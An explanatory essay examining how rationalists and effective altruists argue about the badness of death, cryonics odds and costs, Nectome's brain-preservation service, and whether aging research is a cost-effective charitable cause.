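# How rationalists and effective altruists view aging, cryonics and life extension

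## The argument that death is bad at any age

The rationalist community is a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and humanity's long-term future. It grew around Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote together in the late 2000s, and LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009. Many members think death is bad at any age. Some have signed up for cryonics, the preservation of a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that future technology can revive them.

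Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or hour. Effective altruists and rationalists share members and some history. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes an early mailing list of about a hundred people on which Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others worked out a common outlook on technology and human limits. Gleiberman, a critic of effective altruism, goes further and places the movement's founders in an online subculture that formed in the mid-2000s around Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and the longevity advocate Aubrey de Grey, among others. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, however, faults critics for assuming that anyone who holds one of these views holds them all. The two groups do differ on aging. Effective altruists mostly grant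 that it does great harm, but they have seldom made it a priority.

This outlook is transhumanism, which LessWrong's *Transhumanism* page defines as support for enhancing humans beyond their current limits with advanced technology. It includes support for life extension, which can be moderate or indefinite. Moderate life extension would let more people live healthily to ages that a few already reach, such as 100 or 110. Indefinite life extension would remove any fixed limit. Many people want the first but resist the second.

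### A rule with no age limit

Yudkowsky's short essay "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism" (2007) tries to show that anyone who supports saving lives has no good reason to object to extending them. He first asks whether you should save an unconscious six-year-old girl on a railway track, then whether you should cure a 45-year-old man of a debilitating illness that won't kill him. He answers yes to both and insists that neither is a trick question.

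If those answers follow from a general rule, it is that life and health are good while death and sickness are bad. The rule has no age limit, so it covers both a 95-year-old dying of old age and a 120-year-old who is starting to feel slightly unwell. Medicine should save the first and restore the second to full vigor if it can.

Yudkowsky asks anyone who would limit the rule to say at exactly what age another healthy year turns from a benefit into a harm, and why at that age. He also argues that a rule with no exceptions is simpler, because it takes less information to write down than the same rule with a cutoff, so anyone who wants a cutoff must justify it. He applies the same argument to intelligence. If it is good to protect a boy from a disease that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110, it should be good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120.

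In the last step, Yudkowsky separates whether a long life is desirable from whether it is possible. He thinks a healthy life of X years would be worth having for every X, if someone could have it, and treats whether a human body can last that long as a question for experiment. The novelty of the means doesn't matter to him either, because he sees a stretcher, penicillin and some future nanotechnology all as ways of saving a life.

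The essay's strongest argument is its challenge to name an age after which death stops being bad, which is hard to do. Its appeal to simplicity is weaker. Scientists favor simple theories partly because they are harder to adjust to fit the data. It isn't obvious that a similar reason applies to theories of what is good, and Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that human values are complicated and don't reduce to a single principle. A critic can also avoid naming a cutoff by granting that every extra year is good but holding that later years are worth less than earlier ones.

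### How much a longer life is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a life of T years is worth √T. One more year then adds about 1/(2√T), which shrinks as T grows but never reaches zero. Someone who values lives this way can say yes to every X, as Yudkowsky asks. But if 160 years of life could go to one person or be split equally between two, the single life would be worth √160, or about 12.6, while the two 80-year lives would be worth about 8.9 each, or 17.9 in total. Splitting the years produces more total value, even though a longer life is always better for the person living it.

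A participant in LessWrong's *Open Thread, February 15-29, 2012* (2012) summarized the moral idea behind such sums as the view that years of life are in finite supply and are better spread over more people than concentrated in a few. The supporting intuition is that most people would save a young child before an old person, partly because the child has more years left and partly because it seems unfair for the child to die so much sooner.

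The answer also depends on whose lives count. If a treatment gave a woman of 80 another 80 healthy years, the value of her life would rise by 3.7, from 8.9 to 12.6. Without the treatment, she dies and is replaced by a person who would otherwise never have existed, who lives to 80, a life worth 8.9. On an impersonal view, which counts all lives, including those of people who may or may not come to exist, replacing her does more good, because 8.9 is more than 3.7. On a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome only by its effects on particular people, here those alive now, the treatment is better because the new person's life doesn't count. If the 80 years would instead go to a child who is already alive and will die without help, both views favor the child.

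Commenters on Yudkowsky's *You Only Live Twice* (2008), a post urging readers to sign up for cryonics, raised a version of this. One agreed that a future containing people alive today is worth more than one with the same number of new people, but asked whether the difference outweighed what today's people would give up to get there, since any one survivor can account for only a tiny part of the future's value.

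The square root is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Under the impersonal sum, 160 lives of one year each would be worth 160, more than any option above, and nobody believes that. One repair is to subtract a fixed amount c from the value of every life, for the dependent years at its start and the grief at its end, so that a life of T years is worth √T − c. The two 80-year lives are then worth more than the single 160-year life only if c is below about 5.2. No one knows what c is, or whether the true curve looks anything like a square root. The comparison also assumes that a long-lived person takes up room that someone else would have had, so it doesn't apply to a treatment that adds years without preventing births.

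The example does show a gap in the argument. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an extra year of life is good, but the rule doesn't specify how good. A donor with a limited budget can therefore accept every step of the essay and still fund something else first.

### Would an endless life become tedious?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that living longer would eventually go from good to bad. His example, which *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) quotes at length, is the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her, and at 342 she has reached a state of "boredom, indifference, and coldness". Williams held that living forever would inevitably end this way for any human, whatever their temperament. He argued that if her character stays the same, everything that can happen to a person of that character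 will eventually have happened to her. If it changes enough for her to keep finding new interests, it is no longer clear that she is the same person who wanted to go on living.

In 2002, Yudkowsky published *Fun Theory*, a page of questions that included whether eternal life would be boring. He later replaced it with a series of posts. The forum's own *Fun Theory* page describes the subject as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. It notes that conservatives routinely treat endless boredom as a decisive argument against extending life.

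His main reply is *Complex Novelty* (2008). It opens with a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his mind to love woodwork and has so far carved 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying and asks whether a long-lived mind would run out of better things to do. He concedes to the pessimists that learning is fun but uses fun up, because nobody can have the same insight twice. A first Rubik's Cube teaches general ideas such as parity, and a larger cube then teaches much less. He also concedes that a smarter mind learns faster and so exhausts its material sooner.

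Yudkowsky contrasts this with the chimpanzee, which can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human but can't understand a Rubik's Cube. Problems are fun for a mind when they lie between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind grows, some problems become too easy, while others that were out of reach become merely very hard. The number of problems that a brain of size N can represent grows like 2 to the power N. Yudkowsky argues that even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as fast as N squared, there would be more than anyone could bear to work through while staying at one level of intelligence.

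Yudkowsky also draws an argument from the theory of computation. The Busy Beaver function gives the largest number of steps that a simple computer with N internal states can run before it halts, starting from a blank tape. Its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and it eventually grows faster than any function a program can compute. He says this suggests, but doesn't prove, that there is an endless supply of insights that don't reduce to earlier ones.

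Readers quickly found weak points in his argument. One accused him of equivocating, since insight may be fun without fun being the same thing as insight, and said that an eternity of proving useless theorems sounded like the punishment of Sisyphus. Another argued that if people could copy insights directly from brain to brain, a discovery would be fun only if it was new to everyone, and solving the next arbitrary puzzle would be no better than carving the next table leg. The blog post *Implementations of immortality* (2018) makes the related complaint that although almost every game of Go is unique, a player would still tire of Go, and then of board games altogether.

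Yudkowsky avoids the first half of Williams's dilemma, boredom, by letting the mind grow without limit, but that growth raises the second half, whether the same person survives. His best answer is in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which proposes that a mind should never tire of its highest-level commitments, such as caring about other minds, or of basic operations like breathing, and should look for novelty in between. If a person's identity depends mostly on the highest-level commitments, centuries of new interests needn't replace the person. Whether it does is an open question that Fun Theory doesn't settle. *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014) offers forgetting as a simpler solution, since someone with a bad enough memory could repeatedly enjoy even meeting a friend for the first time.

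Williams's argument about tedium matters less for life extension than it first seems. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish several kinds of immortality and boredom, and argue that immortality need not be boring on various readings of the two words. Williams was also writing about a life that never ends, whereas a person who stopped aging could still die in an accident. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, that person would live about a thousand years on average. Erler, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, adds that advocates of life extension typically don't propose to force it on anyone. Someone who had had enough could stop. Tedium is therefore a reason to doubt that an enormously long life would be desirable, but a poor reason to refuse another fifty years.

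### What would be lost

The freedom to stop living is worth less if long health makes death harder to face. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, thinks long health would have that effect. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (The New Atlantis, 2003), he quotes Montaigne on how sickness made him less attached to life, and infers that people could not accept dying without a slow decline.

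Kass never names a cutoff age, and his view doesn't require one. He thinks a life has a shape, roughly three generations long, and that its years are not interchangeable and can't be judged separately. People grow up, then flourish and replace themselves, then spend a last stage savoring life and helping the young. He ties seriousness, the taste for beauty and the bonds of parenthood to the knowledge that time is short. He also asks readers to picture everyone making the same choice. It would be hard to begrudge one person an extra thirty years, but if everybody took them, the young might mature more slowly and the world might become less welcoming to children.

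Kass's argument answers Yudkowsky's challenge more directly than the tedium objection does, because Kass rejects the assumption that goodness adds up year by year. But he accepts that his reasoning also counts against preserving youthful vigor, even if people lived no longer, yet in the same essay he welcomes regenerative treatments for Parkinson's disease and other degenerative disorders. If decline teaches people to let go, it is hard to see why medicine should spare them so much of it. Kass also gives no reason why three generations is the right length for a life, other than that it is the length we have.

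In *Humanism and Transhumanism* (The New Atlantis, 2010), Fred Baumann argues that people acquire an inner life by struggling with necessities, including death, and that people whose will meets no limits have no basis for deciding what to want. He admits that the critics' usual arguments have had little effect. He cites Charles Rubin, who reviewed a philosopher who had suggested 5,000 years as a fair lifespan and asked whether anyone would be readier to die after 4,990 years than after 70. Rubin meant this as an objection to life extension, but it applies equally to the idea that 70 years is enough.

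A blunter charge appears in the reader comments on *Does Anybody Seriously Think We Can Do Better than This?*, a New Atlantis post about a photograph of Audrey Hepburn leaping for joy. Yudkowsky had commented that in a universe this large someone, somewhere, was surely doing better. An unnamed reader replied that Yudkowsky and his comrades "have no interest in understanding just what it is they're remaking". That is a fair reply to this particular comment, because Yudkowsky had not explained what "better" meant. His ally suggested that a talking lizard would be just as impressed by a handsome lizard. This made the problem worse, since the lizard would have no reason to want descendants like Hepburn.

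But the charge is about redesigning people, which is a separate project from keeping them alive. Another commenter observed that Hepburn would have just turned 81 if cancer hadn't killed her, and that it would be nice to still have her around. Even a participant who feared that machines would replace human beings did not object in principle to slowing or reversing aging. Yudkowsky's essay defends longer lives and higher intelligence with one rule, which makes the two projects easy to confuse. The case for longer lives is considerably stronger on its own.

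### Death as an enemy on LessWrong

Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), which LessWrong members have cited for years, is the best-known story expressing the rationalist attitude to death. A dragon, which stands for aging, demands thousands of human lives every day. Over the centuries people come to regard the tribute as natural, and wise men explain that it gives life meaning. When engineers finally build a missile that kills the dragon, the king grieves for everyone who would have lived had they started sooner. The fable adds a point missing from Yudkowsky's essay, that people die because of delay. But Bostrom stipulates that the weapon works and that the dragon's absence has no downside, and Kass would dispute the second assumption.

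Yudkowsky similarly wrote in *You Only Live Twice* that cryonicists have decided that their own deaths and everyone else's "are not part of the plan". He argued that people once accepted infant death and slavery as part of the plan too, and then stopped. He ends the post with a plea to the reader to live, and mentions that his brother died.

Advocates of life extension use the word "deathism", usually disparagingly, for the acceptance of death as natural or good. In the comments on *The Tedium of Discussing Boredom in Connection With Enhanced Longevity* (2010), a post on the longevity site Fight Aging!, one reader complained that "deathist" pundits presume to speak for everybody else. That is a reasonable complaint against anyone who would forbid life extension treatment, but it doesn't apply to a person who has thought about it and doesn't want more time for themselves.

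Such people also post on LessWrong. One commented under *You Only Live Twice* that they did not fear nonexistence, so even a small chance of waking in a horrible world was reason enough to decline cryonics. The idea that nonexistence is nothing to fear goes back to Epicurus, who argued that the dead are not there to suffer from being dead. The standard reply from Yudkowsky's side is that death harms people by taking away the good years they would otherwise have had. That reply works only to the extent that those years would be good, which this commenter doubted.

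In the same thread, an intensive-care nurse described dreaming of a diagnosis of aggressive cancer and wanting to refuse treatment, but feeling pressure from "more aggressively anti-death members of the rationality community", who might take a refusal as a sign of not caring about them. The nurse knew first-hand how horrific many life-saving treatments are and how much quality of life a patient can lose. Yudkowsky's rule holds that life and health are both good, and in all his examples the same choice serves both. In intensive care the two often conflict, and the rule gives no way to weigh one against the other.

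## The case for cryonics and the doubts about it

Cryonics is a plan for people who think death is bad at any age but may die long before anyone learns to stop aging. In Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, the preservation researcher Aurelia Song traces cryonics back to 1949, when the biologist Christopher Polge froze sperm cells and thawed them alive. In 1964 Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, argued in a book that preserving whole people might be just as simple.

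A cryonics team waits until the customer is legally dead, replaces much of the water in the body with cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, and cools the body or head in liquid nitrogen to −196°C. Tissue that cold barely changes for thousands of years, but nobody yet knows how to revive a person preserved this way.

### Five things that must go right

Cryonics succeeds for a customer only if several things all happen. The table assigns each one a probability, assuming that everything above it has happened. The numbers are invented for illustration.

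| Condition | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's information survives dying and preservation | 30% | 30% |
| Someone develops a way to revive the person | 50% | 15% |
| Storage lasts until then | 40% | 6% |
| Someone chooses to revive this customer | 70% | 4.2% |
| The result is the same person | 70% | 2.9% |

Revival could mean repairing the body, or running the person's mind on a computer (whole brain emulation) from a detailed scan of the brain.

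In *We Don't Have To Die* (2021), Robin Hanson calculates how likely revival must be for cryonics to be worth its price. He takes the $28,000 that the cheaper of the two most popular providers charges, doubles it to cover other expenses, and values a revived life at $7 million, a standard figure for the value of a life. Dividing $56,000 by $7 million gives a break-even chance of 0.8%, well below the 2.9% in the example. But if the chance in the first row is 5% instead of 30%, the total falls to about 0.5% and the purchase no longer makes sense.

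The $7 million value placed on a life is questionable. Economists base such figures on what people pay to avoid small risks of dying soon, and many people would pay less for a life among strangers in a distant century. But Hanson puts the chance of success at 5% or more, and at 5% cryonics is worth its price even if the revived life is worth only a sixth of the standard figure.

### Yudkowsky's case

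In *You Only Live Twice*, Yudkowsky presents the cost as trivial. He was under 30 and was paying $120 a year for membership of the Cryonics Institute, the cheaper provider, and $180 a year for life insurance that would more than cover the procedure. A healthy 40-year-old who commented on his later post *Normal Cryonics* (2010) had received a quote of $1,900 a year for lifelong cover of $200,000.

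In *You Only Live Twice*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares freezing someone to wiping a hard drive. He argues that specialists can sometimes recover overwritten data, so anyone who wants a secret gone should burn the drive, and that freezing likewise "is not a secure way to erase a person". Commenters objected that recovering overwritten data is close to impossible in practice, and one compared a frozen brain to a letter dissolved in acid. Another pointed to an operation in which surgeons chill a patient and stop the circulation, which suggests that a person's identity doesn't depend on uninterrupted brain activity. The operation is good evidence that memories have a physical form, but not that this form survives years in liquid nitrogen. The hard drive comparison isn't evidence of that either, since it only shows that information is difficult to destroy completely.

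Yudkowsky also answers people who doubt that the revived person would be them. If they care about physical continuity, the future could put the same atoms back in their old places. He thinks this would achieve nothing, because in quantum mechanics particles of the same kind have no individual identities. In his view, successful cryonics preserves anything about you that a night's sleep preserves. The comparison with sleep works well for a repaired brain but less well for emulation, which could produce a second copy of the person.

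He also thinks signing up expresses a belief that human lives are worth saving consistently, and at least a little hope about the future. He says people who don't sign up have lost that hope or their will to live. This doesn't follow, because someone who loves life but puts the odds of cryonics working at one in ten thousand has an ordinary reason to decline. One commenter thought the post read like an attempt at religious conversion.

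*Normal Cryonics* describes a gathering in Florida for young people who had signed up for cryonics. They struck Yudkowsky as ordinary couples, scientists and sound technicians, and some had enrolled their children at birth. He asks readers to imagine a world where everyone has cryonics by default, and doubts that anyone there would cancel it to save $300 a year. He is probably right, but people would be just as slow to cancel if cryonics were worthless, so the thought experiment shows that people follow custom but not which custom is better.

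The post's most notorious line is that parents who can afford cryonics for their children and don't buy it are "lousy" parents. Suppose a child has a 0.5% chance of dying before adulthood and cryonics has the 2.9% chance of success from the table. If a life is valued at $7 million, coverage through childhood is worth about $1,000, or less than $60 a year. That is about half of what Yudkowsky paid for membership alone, so the accusation is justified only if the chance of success is much higher than 2.9%.

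### Hanson's case and Caplan's objection

Hanson relies much more on emulation. In *We Agree* (2008), he conceded that freezing may do more damage than whatever was killing the patient. But an emulation requires only a brain that a future scanner can read, not one that works. He thought it more likely than not that emulation would arrive and that frozen brains would hold enough information for it. In 2021 he added that the information that makes someone a particular person is a tiny part of what the brain contains, and that the brain stores it redundantly.

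Hanson worries most that the storage organization will fail and let its customers thaw, as one did. He puts the other main risks together at well under 50%, so an overall chance of success as low as 5% allows for storage failing at least nine times in ten. He estimates that a million customers would cut costs tenfold and raise reliability tenfold. In 2008 a commenter pointed out a tension with Hanson's argument that people in the future would be willing to revive today's customers because there are so few. His answer is that customers can set aside a small investment, which would grow over the decades until it paid for their revival.

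Some people fear being revived in a future where they would be tortured. Hanson asked his Twitter followers how likely they would be to torture a person from ancient times who was revived and placed in their power. They gave similar answers about a random older person alive today. Since societies restrain most would-be torturers of the living, he expects future societies to protect revived people too. This is a reasonable reply to the fear of individual cruelty, but it is less reassuring about a future with bad institutions, where whoever held an emulation could copy it and run it as often as they liked.

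The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, raised a different objection on Econlib (2009). He told Hanson that an upload would be a simulation, not Hanson. He asked whether Hanson would still be alive if someone uploaded him while he was alive and then shot the original. Hanson replied that he would have "just got smaller", and that it depends on what you choose to define as you. Caplan asked why, in that case, Hanson didn't save himself the trouble and identify with his Y chromosome or his writings. Hanson said there were limits to what a person can identify with.

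That answer is weak because it doesn't explain where the limits come from. Hanson gave a better one in 2021, when he suggested that an emulation could at first be as similar to you as you are to your self of twenty years ago. Most people think they survived the last twenty years. Caplan can reply that the earlier self was never around to object to being replaced, whereas the man facing the shotgun would be.

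Caplan's objection weakens the case for cryonics less than the case for uploading. Ben Best, then president of the Cryonics Institute, commented that most customers hope to get their own bodies back, restored and young. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, asked whether insisting on biological repair would really turn a good bet into a bad one. Suppose, in the table's example, that repair has a 10% chance of ever becoming possible, compared with 50% for revival of any kind, but a repaired person is certainly the same person. The total is then 0.84%, almost exactly Hanson's break-even point.

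### Why so few people sign up

Hanson estimated in 2021 that cryonics organizations had frozen about 500 people in 54 years and had signed up about 3,000 more. He blames conformity for the low numbers. More than a tenth of his health economics students think the odds of success are good enough to justify buying cryonics, but none ever buy it. He says spouses often divorce people who sign up, but not people who spend similar sums to send their ashes into space, which seems less weird.

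In a comment on *Normal Cryonics*, Steve Harris, a physician and longtime member of Alcor, the other large provider, blamed what he called the creep factor, because signing up forces people to think about their own corpse in detail. He told of a young man who won a free Alcor membership with an essay on why he wanted one, and then couldn't go through with it. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl also turned down a free place, and eventually admitted that the reason wasn't the odds. Cost can't explain either refusal. Other commenters complained about the paperwork, and one listed sixteen steps.

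### Blocked vessels, long delays and ice

Laboratory evidence adds the most to the first row of the table. When the heart stops, blood vessels in the brain start to clog and swell shut within minutes. Cryoprotectant can't reach tissue beyond a blockage, so that tissue freezes. The LessWrong post *Nectome* (2026), a cryonics customer's account of visiting the preservation company of that name, suggests that ice then shreds essential brain regions. Most people die at an unplanned time and place, so the cryonics team often arrives hours or even days late.

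*How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of how well fluid can still flow through the brain after its blood supply stops. In one experiment on cats, the share of the forebrain that blood failed to reach rose from 21% after five minutes of cardiac arrest to 42% after 15 minutes and 70% after 30. But results varied enormously between experiments. After a 15-minute stoppage, flow traced with carbon particles reached anywhere from 5% to 90% of the brain. The reviewers, who all work for brain preservation organizations, found that flow clearly declined with time, but they found no consistent cutoff. In some donated human bodies, fluid still reached parts of the brain days after death, although the tissue was already decaying by then.

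Ice is less of a problem where the cryoprotectant reaches the tissue. An abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist nonprofit, describes rabbit brains with no visible ice damage after treatment with M22, a standard mixture. But M22 draws water out of cells, and the brains had shrunk enough to obscure their fine structure. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses a human patient from the same research who had two days of low oxygen before death and a further three-hour delay. Samples of his cortex were severely shrunken, but synapses, the connections between brain cells, were still recognizable, and partly diluting the M22 restored the cells' normal shape. This is better than critics of cryonics might expect from such a bad case. However, the cortex samples may make preservation look better than it was elsewhere in the brain, since one study in the review found the worst blockages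 in deeper structures.

### Nectome's offer

Song founded Nectome to avoid both the delay and the shrinkage. She announced its service on LessWrong in *Less Dead* (March 2026), calling it a version of cryonics that isn't a Pascal's wager (a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize).

The method is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. After legal death, the team connects pumps to the circulatory system, washes out the blood and sends in glutaraldehyde, a chemical that bonds proteins together within seconds. This fixes the tissue in place, so cryoprotectant can enter slowly without crushing the cells. The body then stays stable for months at room temperature, which allows time for an open-casket funeral before storage at −32°C. In 2018 Song won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a pig's brain so well that researchers could trace its connections. But fixed tissue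 is much harder to revive directly. Nectome takes no position on how revival should happen, but a customer who shares Caplan's view of uploading has reason to prefer traditional cryonics.

The prize-winning procedure began before death, which the law doesn't allow for people, so the company had to find out how long after death it could wait to begin. The abstract of the company's pig study, reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (2026), puts the limit at about 14 minutes between cardiac arrest and the start of the blood washout. *Less Dead* gives a stricter limit of 12 minutes for customers.

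In the study of five pigs, the first two attempts failed and the next three succeeded. According to Kalfus and colleagues, the 14-minute figure comes from one success after 13.8 minutes and failures after 18.3 and 22.8. If there is a sharp limit, these results only place it somewhere between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes. A LessWrong commenter also attributed the first two failures to misplaced tubes. If so, delay may not have been the only cause. The study shows that good preservation after death is possible, but three successes in healthy animals are a weak guide to how often it will work in old, sick people.

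Because of the time limit, Nectome accepts only people whose deaths are planned. A customer must be terminally ill and travel to Oregon, where adults whom doctors expect to die within six months can obtain drugs to end their lives. This excludes people who die suddenly and most people with dementia, who usually lose the legal capacity to consent before they qualify. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports ethicists' concern that tying assisted dying to a commercial service could strain the intent of the law and make consent harder to judge. A patient whose disease is damaging the brain would have a reason to die weeks earlier to improve the chance of revival.

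The list price is $250,000, though early buyers could pay $100,000. At the full price, Hanson's break-even chance rises from 0.8% to 3.6%. If fixation raised the first row of the table from 30% to 70%, the total would be 6.9%. The offer could therefore be worth the money to someone who accepts emulation and can afford it.

Replies on LessWrong were mixed. One commenter had already signed up, mainly because he expects cryonics organizations to fail and likes that a body could stay safely preserved in permafrost without them. Another was leaning toward paying the $100,000, despite having declined to invest in the company because its revenue forecasts seemed wildly optimistic. A critic said the results were overstated, citing the tiny sample, the lack of published quantitative data and the company's financial interest in the outcome.

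Readers also asked whether preserving structure is enough. Song cites an experiment in which researchers erased memories in mice by stopping synapses from changing size, which suggests that memories depend on something that fixation preserves. In *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*, she adds that fixation holds almost all proteins in place, so it probably captures relevant details that neuroscientists don't yet understand. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by rebuilding a mind from preserved tissue.

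The closest thing to a test so far is a simulated fruit fly from Eon Systems, a company Song helped found. Its simplified brain model follows the wiring of a real fly's brain, and Song takes it as weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate. Commenters pointed out that the leg movements came from separate, ready-made software. One said he would be impressed if a living fly learned something difficult and its upload could then do the same.

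Nectome seems not to have preserved a paying human customer yet. In spring 2026 it was preparing for its first paid preservation, of a dog, and in May Hoodline still described human preservation as a plan. Song has worked on donated human bodies, but her best attempt, which she began about 90 minutes after death, didn't preserve the brain well enough to trace its connections.

### What LessWrong users believe and do

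LessWrong users sign up for cryonics far more often than the general public, though few think it will probably work. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who ran the forum's 2013 survey, compared 93 newcomers with 134 veterans. On average, the newcomers put the chance that cryonics would work at 21%, and none had signed up. The veterans put it at 15%, but 13% of them had signed up. Alexander concluded that time in the community makes people more skeptical of such ideas but more willing to act on a modest chance.

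That is right only if the veterans who signed up are also the skeptical ones, which group averages can't show. About 17 of the 134 veterans (13%) had signed up. If those 17 gave cryonics a 40% chance on average, the other 117 would need to average only about 11% for the group average to be 15%. The veterans who signed up would then be more optimistic than the newcomers, and the skeptical veterans would mostly be people who hadn't signed up. Veterans have also had more time to finish the paperwork.

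The 2023 survey partly fits this explanation. People who had signed up gave a median 17.5% chance of revival, compared with 10% for those still considering it and 5% for those who weren't interested. But the highest median, 30%, came from people who said they wanted to sign up but were procrastinating. Under Hanson's assumptions, a 30% chance is worth about $2.1 million, so the price isn't stopping the procrastinators unless they value a revived life far less than he does.

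## Whether effective altruists should fund aging research

People mostly buy cryonics for themselves and their families, but a treatment that slowed or stopped aging could help nearly everyone. Effective altruists therefore consider donating to aging research and compare it with other ways to spend the same money.

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar.

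Few causes match aging in scale. About 166,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related disease, according to *Why isn’t radical life extension the focus of EA?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fight Aging!'s *Effective Altruism and Effective Research for Human Longevity* (2019) estimates that aging is something like 600 times worse than malaria on mortality alone. That looks about ten times too high, since malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year and aging about 40 million, but a factor of 60 or 70 is still very large. The serious disagreement is over how much a donation would achieve.

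### The price of a second

If two thirds of deaths are age-related, aging kills at least 100,000 people a day, or slightly more than one a second. Bringing a complete cure one second closer would therefore save about one life. *Should Effective Altruists Fund Aging Research?*, a Forum post introducing a short paper, assumes that $5,500 is enough to do this. Saving a life by handing out malaria nets costs roughly the same.

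A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at this rate it costs about $173 billion to bring the cure a year closer, and $1 billion must bring it about two days closer for aging research to match nets. The paper argues that $5,500 must gain at least a second because $173 billion would surely gain at least a year, but this is the same assumption on a larger scale. Aging research is ten times worse than nets if $1 billion gains only five hours, and ten times better if it gains three weeks. A commenter on the post complained that the paper says too little about how much sooner the money would bring the cure, though the rest of the argument depends on it.

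Turchin, Milova and colleagues (2018) estimate a far lower cost of $0.24 per life in *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*. They consider a $60 million trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug that may slow aging. They assume that the drug adds three years to the average life, that the world has 10 billion people, and that medicine becomes able to extend life indefinitely in 2100. An additional 250 million people would then survive until 2100, and dividing the trial's cost by that number gives $0.24 per person.

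The estimated cost per life rises quickly under modestly more pessimistic assumptions. The paper cites an estimate that metformin adds only one year, which triples the cost to $0.72. If the trial also has a one in ten chance of leading to an approved treatment, one person in ten takes it, and indefinite life extension has a one in ten chance of arriving by 2100, the cost rises to $720. That is still cheaper than nets, but no longer thousands of times cheaper.

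A deeper problem with the model is that a trial started ten years later would save nearly all of the same people. The extra survivors are people who would otherwise have died shortly before 2100, so they only need to be taking metformin by then. The donation therefore saves 250 million lives only if nobody else would have paid for the trial for decades.

### CEARCH's estimate

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) looks for promising causes that other effective altruists have missed. One of its staff commented on the Forum that life extension research didn't meet its threshold of ten times the cost-effectiveness of the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. CEARCH's published results rate aging at about 1 times GiveWell's level. By that estimate, aging research is roughly as cost-effective as malaria nets, but much less so than the causes CEARCH favors, such as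 work on hypertension (30 times) and type 2 diabetes (50 times).

The estimate is also very rough. CEARCH rated aging after a "shallow" investigation, which it defines as a week of desk research. CEARCH started from Aubrey de Grey's prediction that ten times the funding would double the speed of research at the SENS Research Foundation, which he then led. If the foundation would otherwise spend $20 million in a year, a gift of X million dollars multiplies that year's progress by ((20 + X)/20)^0.30, where 0.30 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, so a gift of $10 million would produce 13% more progress. A critic replied that the foundation's budget had never come near $20 million. With a budget of $5 million, the same gift would produce 39% more.

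The formula also offers a way to test the $5,500 assumption. The commenter on the paper asked Google's Gemini how much the world spends on aging research and got a rough estimate of $11 billion a year. If de Grey's prediction held for the whole field, an extra $1 billion would produce 2.7% more progress in a year, which would bring the cure about ten days closer. Two days would be enough to match nets, so aging research would break even if it had about a one in five chance of eventually ending aging. This figure is unreliable because it depends on a chatbot's estimate and one enthusiast's guess, but it suggests that the $5,500 assumption isn't absurd.

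These sums count a saved 80-year-old and a saved child equally. Advocates think that undervalues aging research because of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. The calculation that Fight Aging! quotes assumes that everyone who reaches that point gains about 1,000 more years, compared with 30 to 80 for an ordinary life saved. But if later years are worth less than earlier ones, the advantage shrinks. On the square-root curve used earlier to value lives, 1,000 more years for an 80-year-old are worth about four times as much as saving a five-year-old who then lives to 70, compared with 15 times as much if all years count equally.

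### Open Philanthropy's investigation

The most influential study by a funder is Open Philanthropy's *Mechanisms of Aging* (2017). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker close to effective altruism. Two of its scientific advisors, the biochemists Chris Somerville and Heather Youngs, made aging their main priority for about six weeks. Neither had worked on aging before. Nick Beckstead, a program officer, drafted the report. His colleague Claire Zabel checked as many claims as she could on a randomly chosen page of the advisors' work.

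The advisors picked out four research goals:

- Preventing or reversing epigenetic errors, which are changes in how cells switch genes on and off.
- Dealing with senescent cells, which stop dividing but don't die and which cause inflammation. Mice lived about 25% longer after researchers removed some of theirs.
- Restoring stem cells, which replace damaged tissue but become scarcer or less active with age.
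- Growing replacement tissues and organs from reprogrammed adult cells.

They thought some of this work could plausibly add several years of healthy life within 10 to 20 years. Larger gains would probably take decades and depend on better general tools, such as ways to deliver a drug only to chosen cells. The report suggests that a funder who, 30 years earlier, wanted to defeat aging should have supported gene sequencing, microscopy and basic cell biology rather than "aging research" as such. This is a good argument for funding basic science, but it weakens the case for treating aging as a separate cause.

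Aging research looks neglected if only work on the basic mechanisms of aging counts, but much less so if research on Alzheimer's and other diseases of old age counts too. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported spending $2.7 billion on aging research in 2015, but classified only $177 million of its budget as aging biology. Nonprofits spent about $80 million a year, and companies focused on aging had raised around $1 billion in total. The Forum's *Aging research* page says the NIH spent less than 2% of its budget on aging in 2019, a figure that must be based on a different definition from the $2.7 billion.

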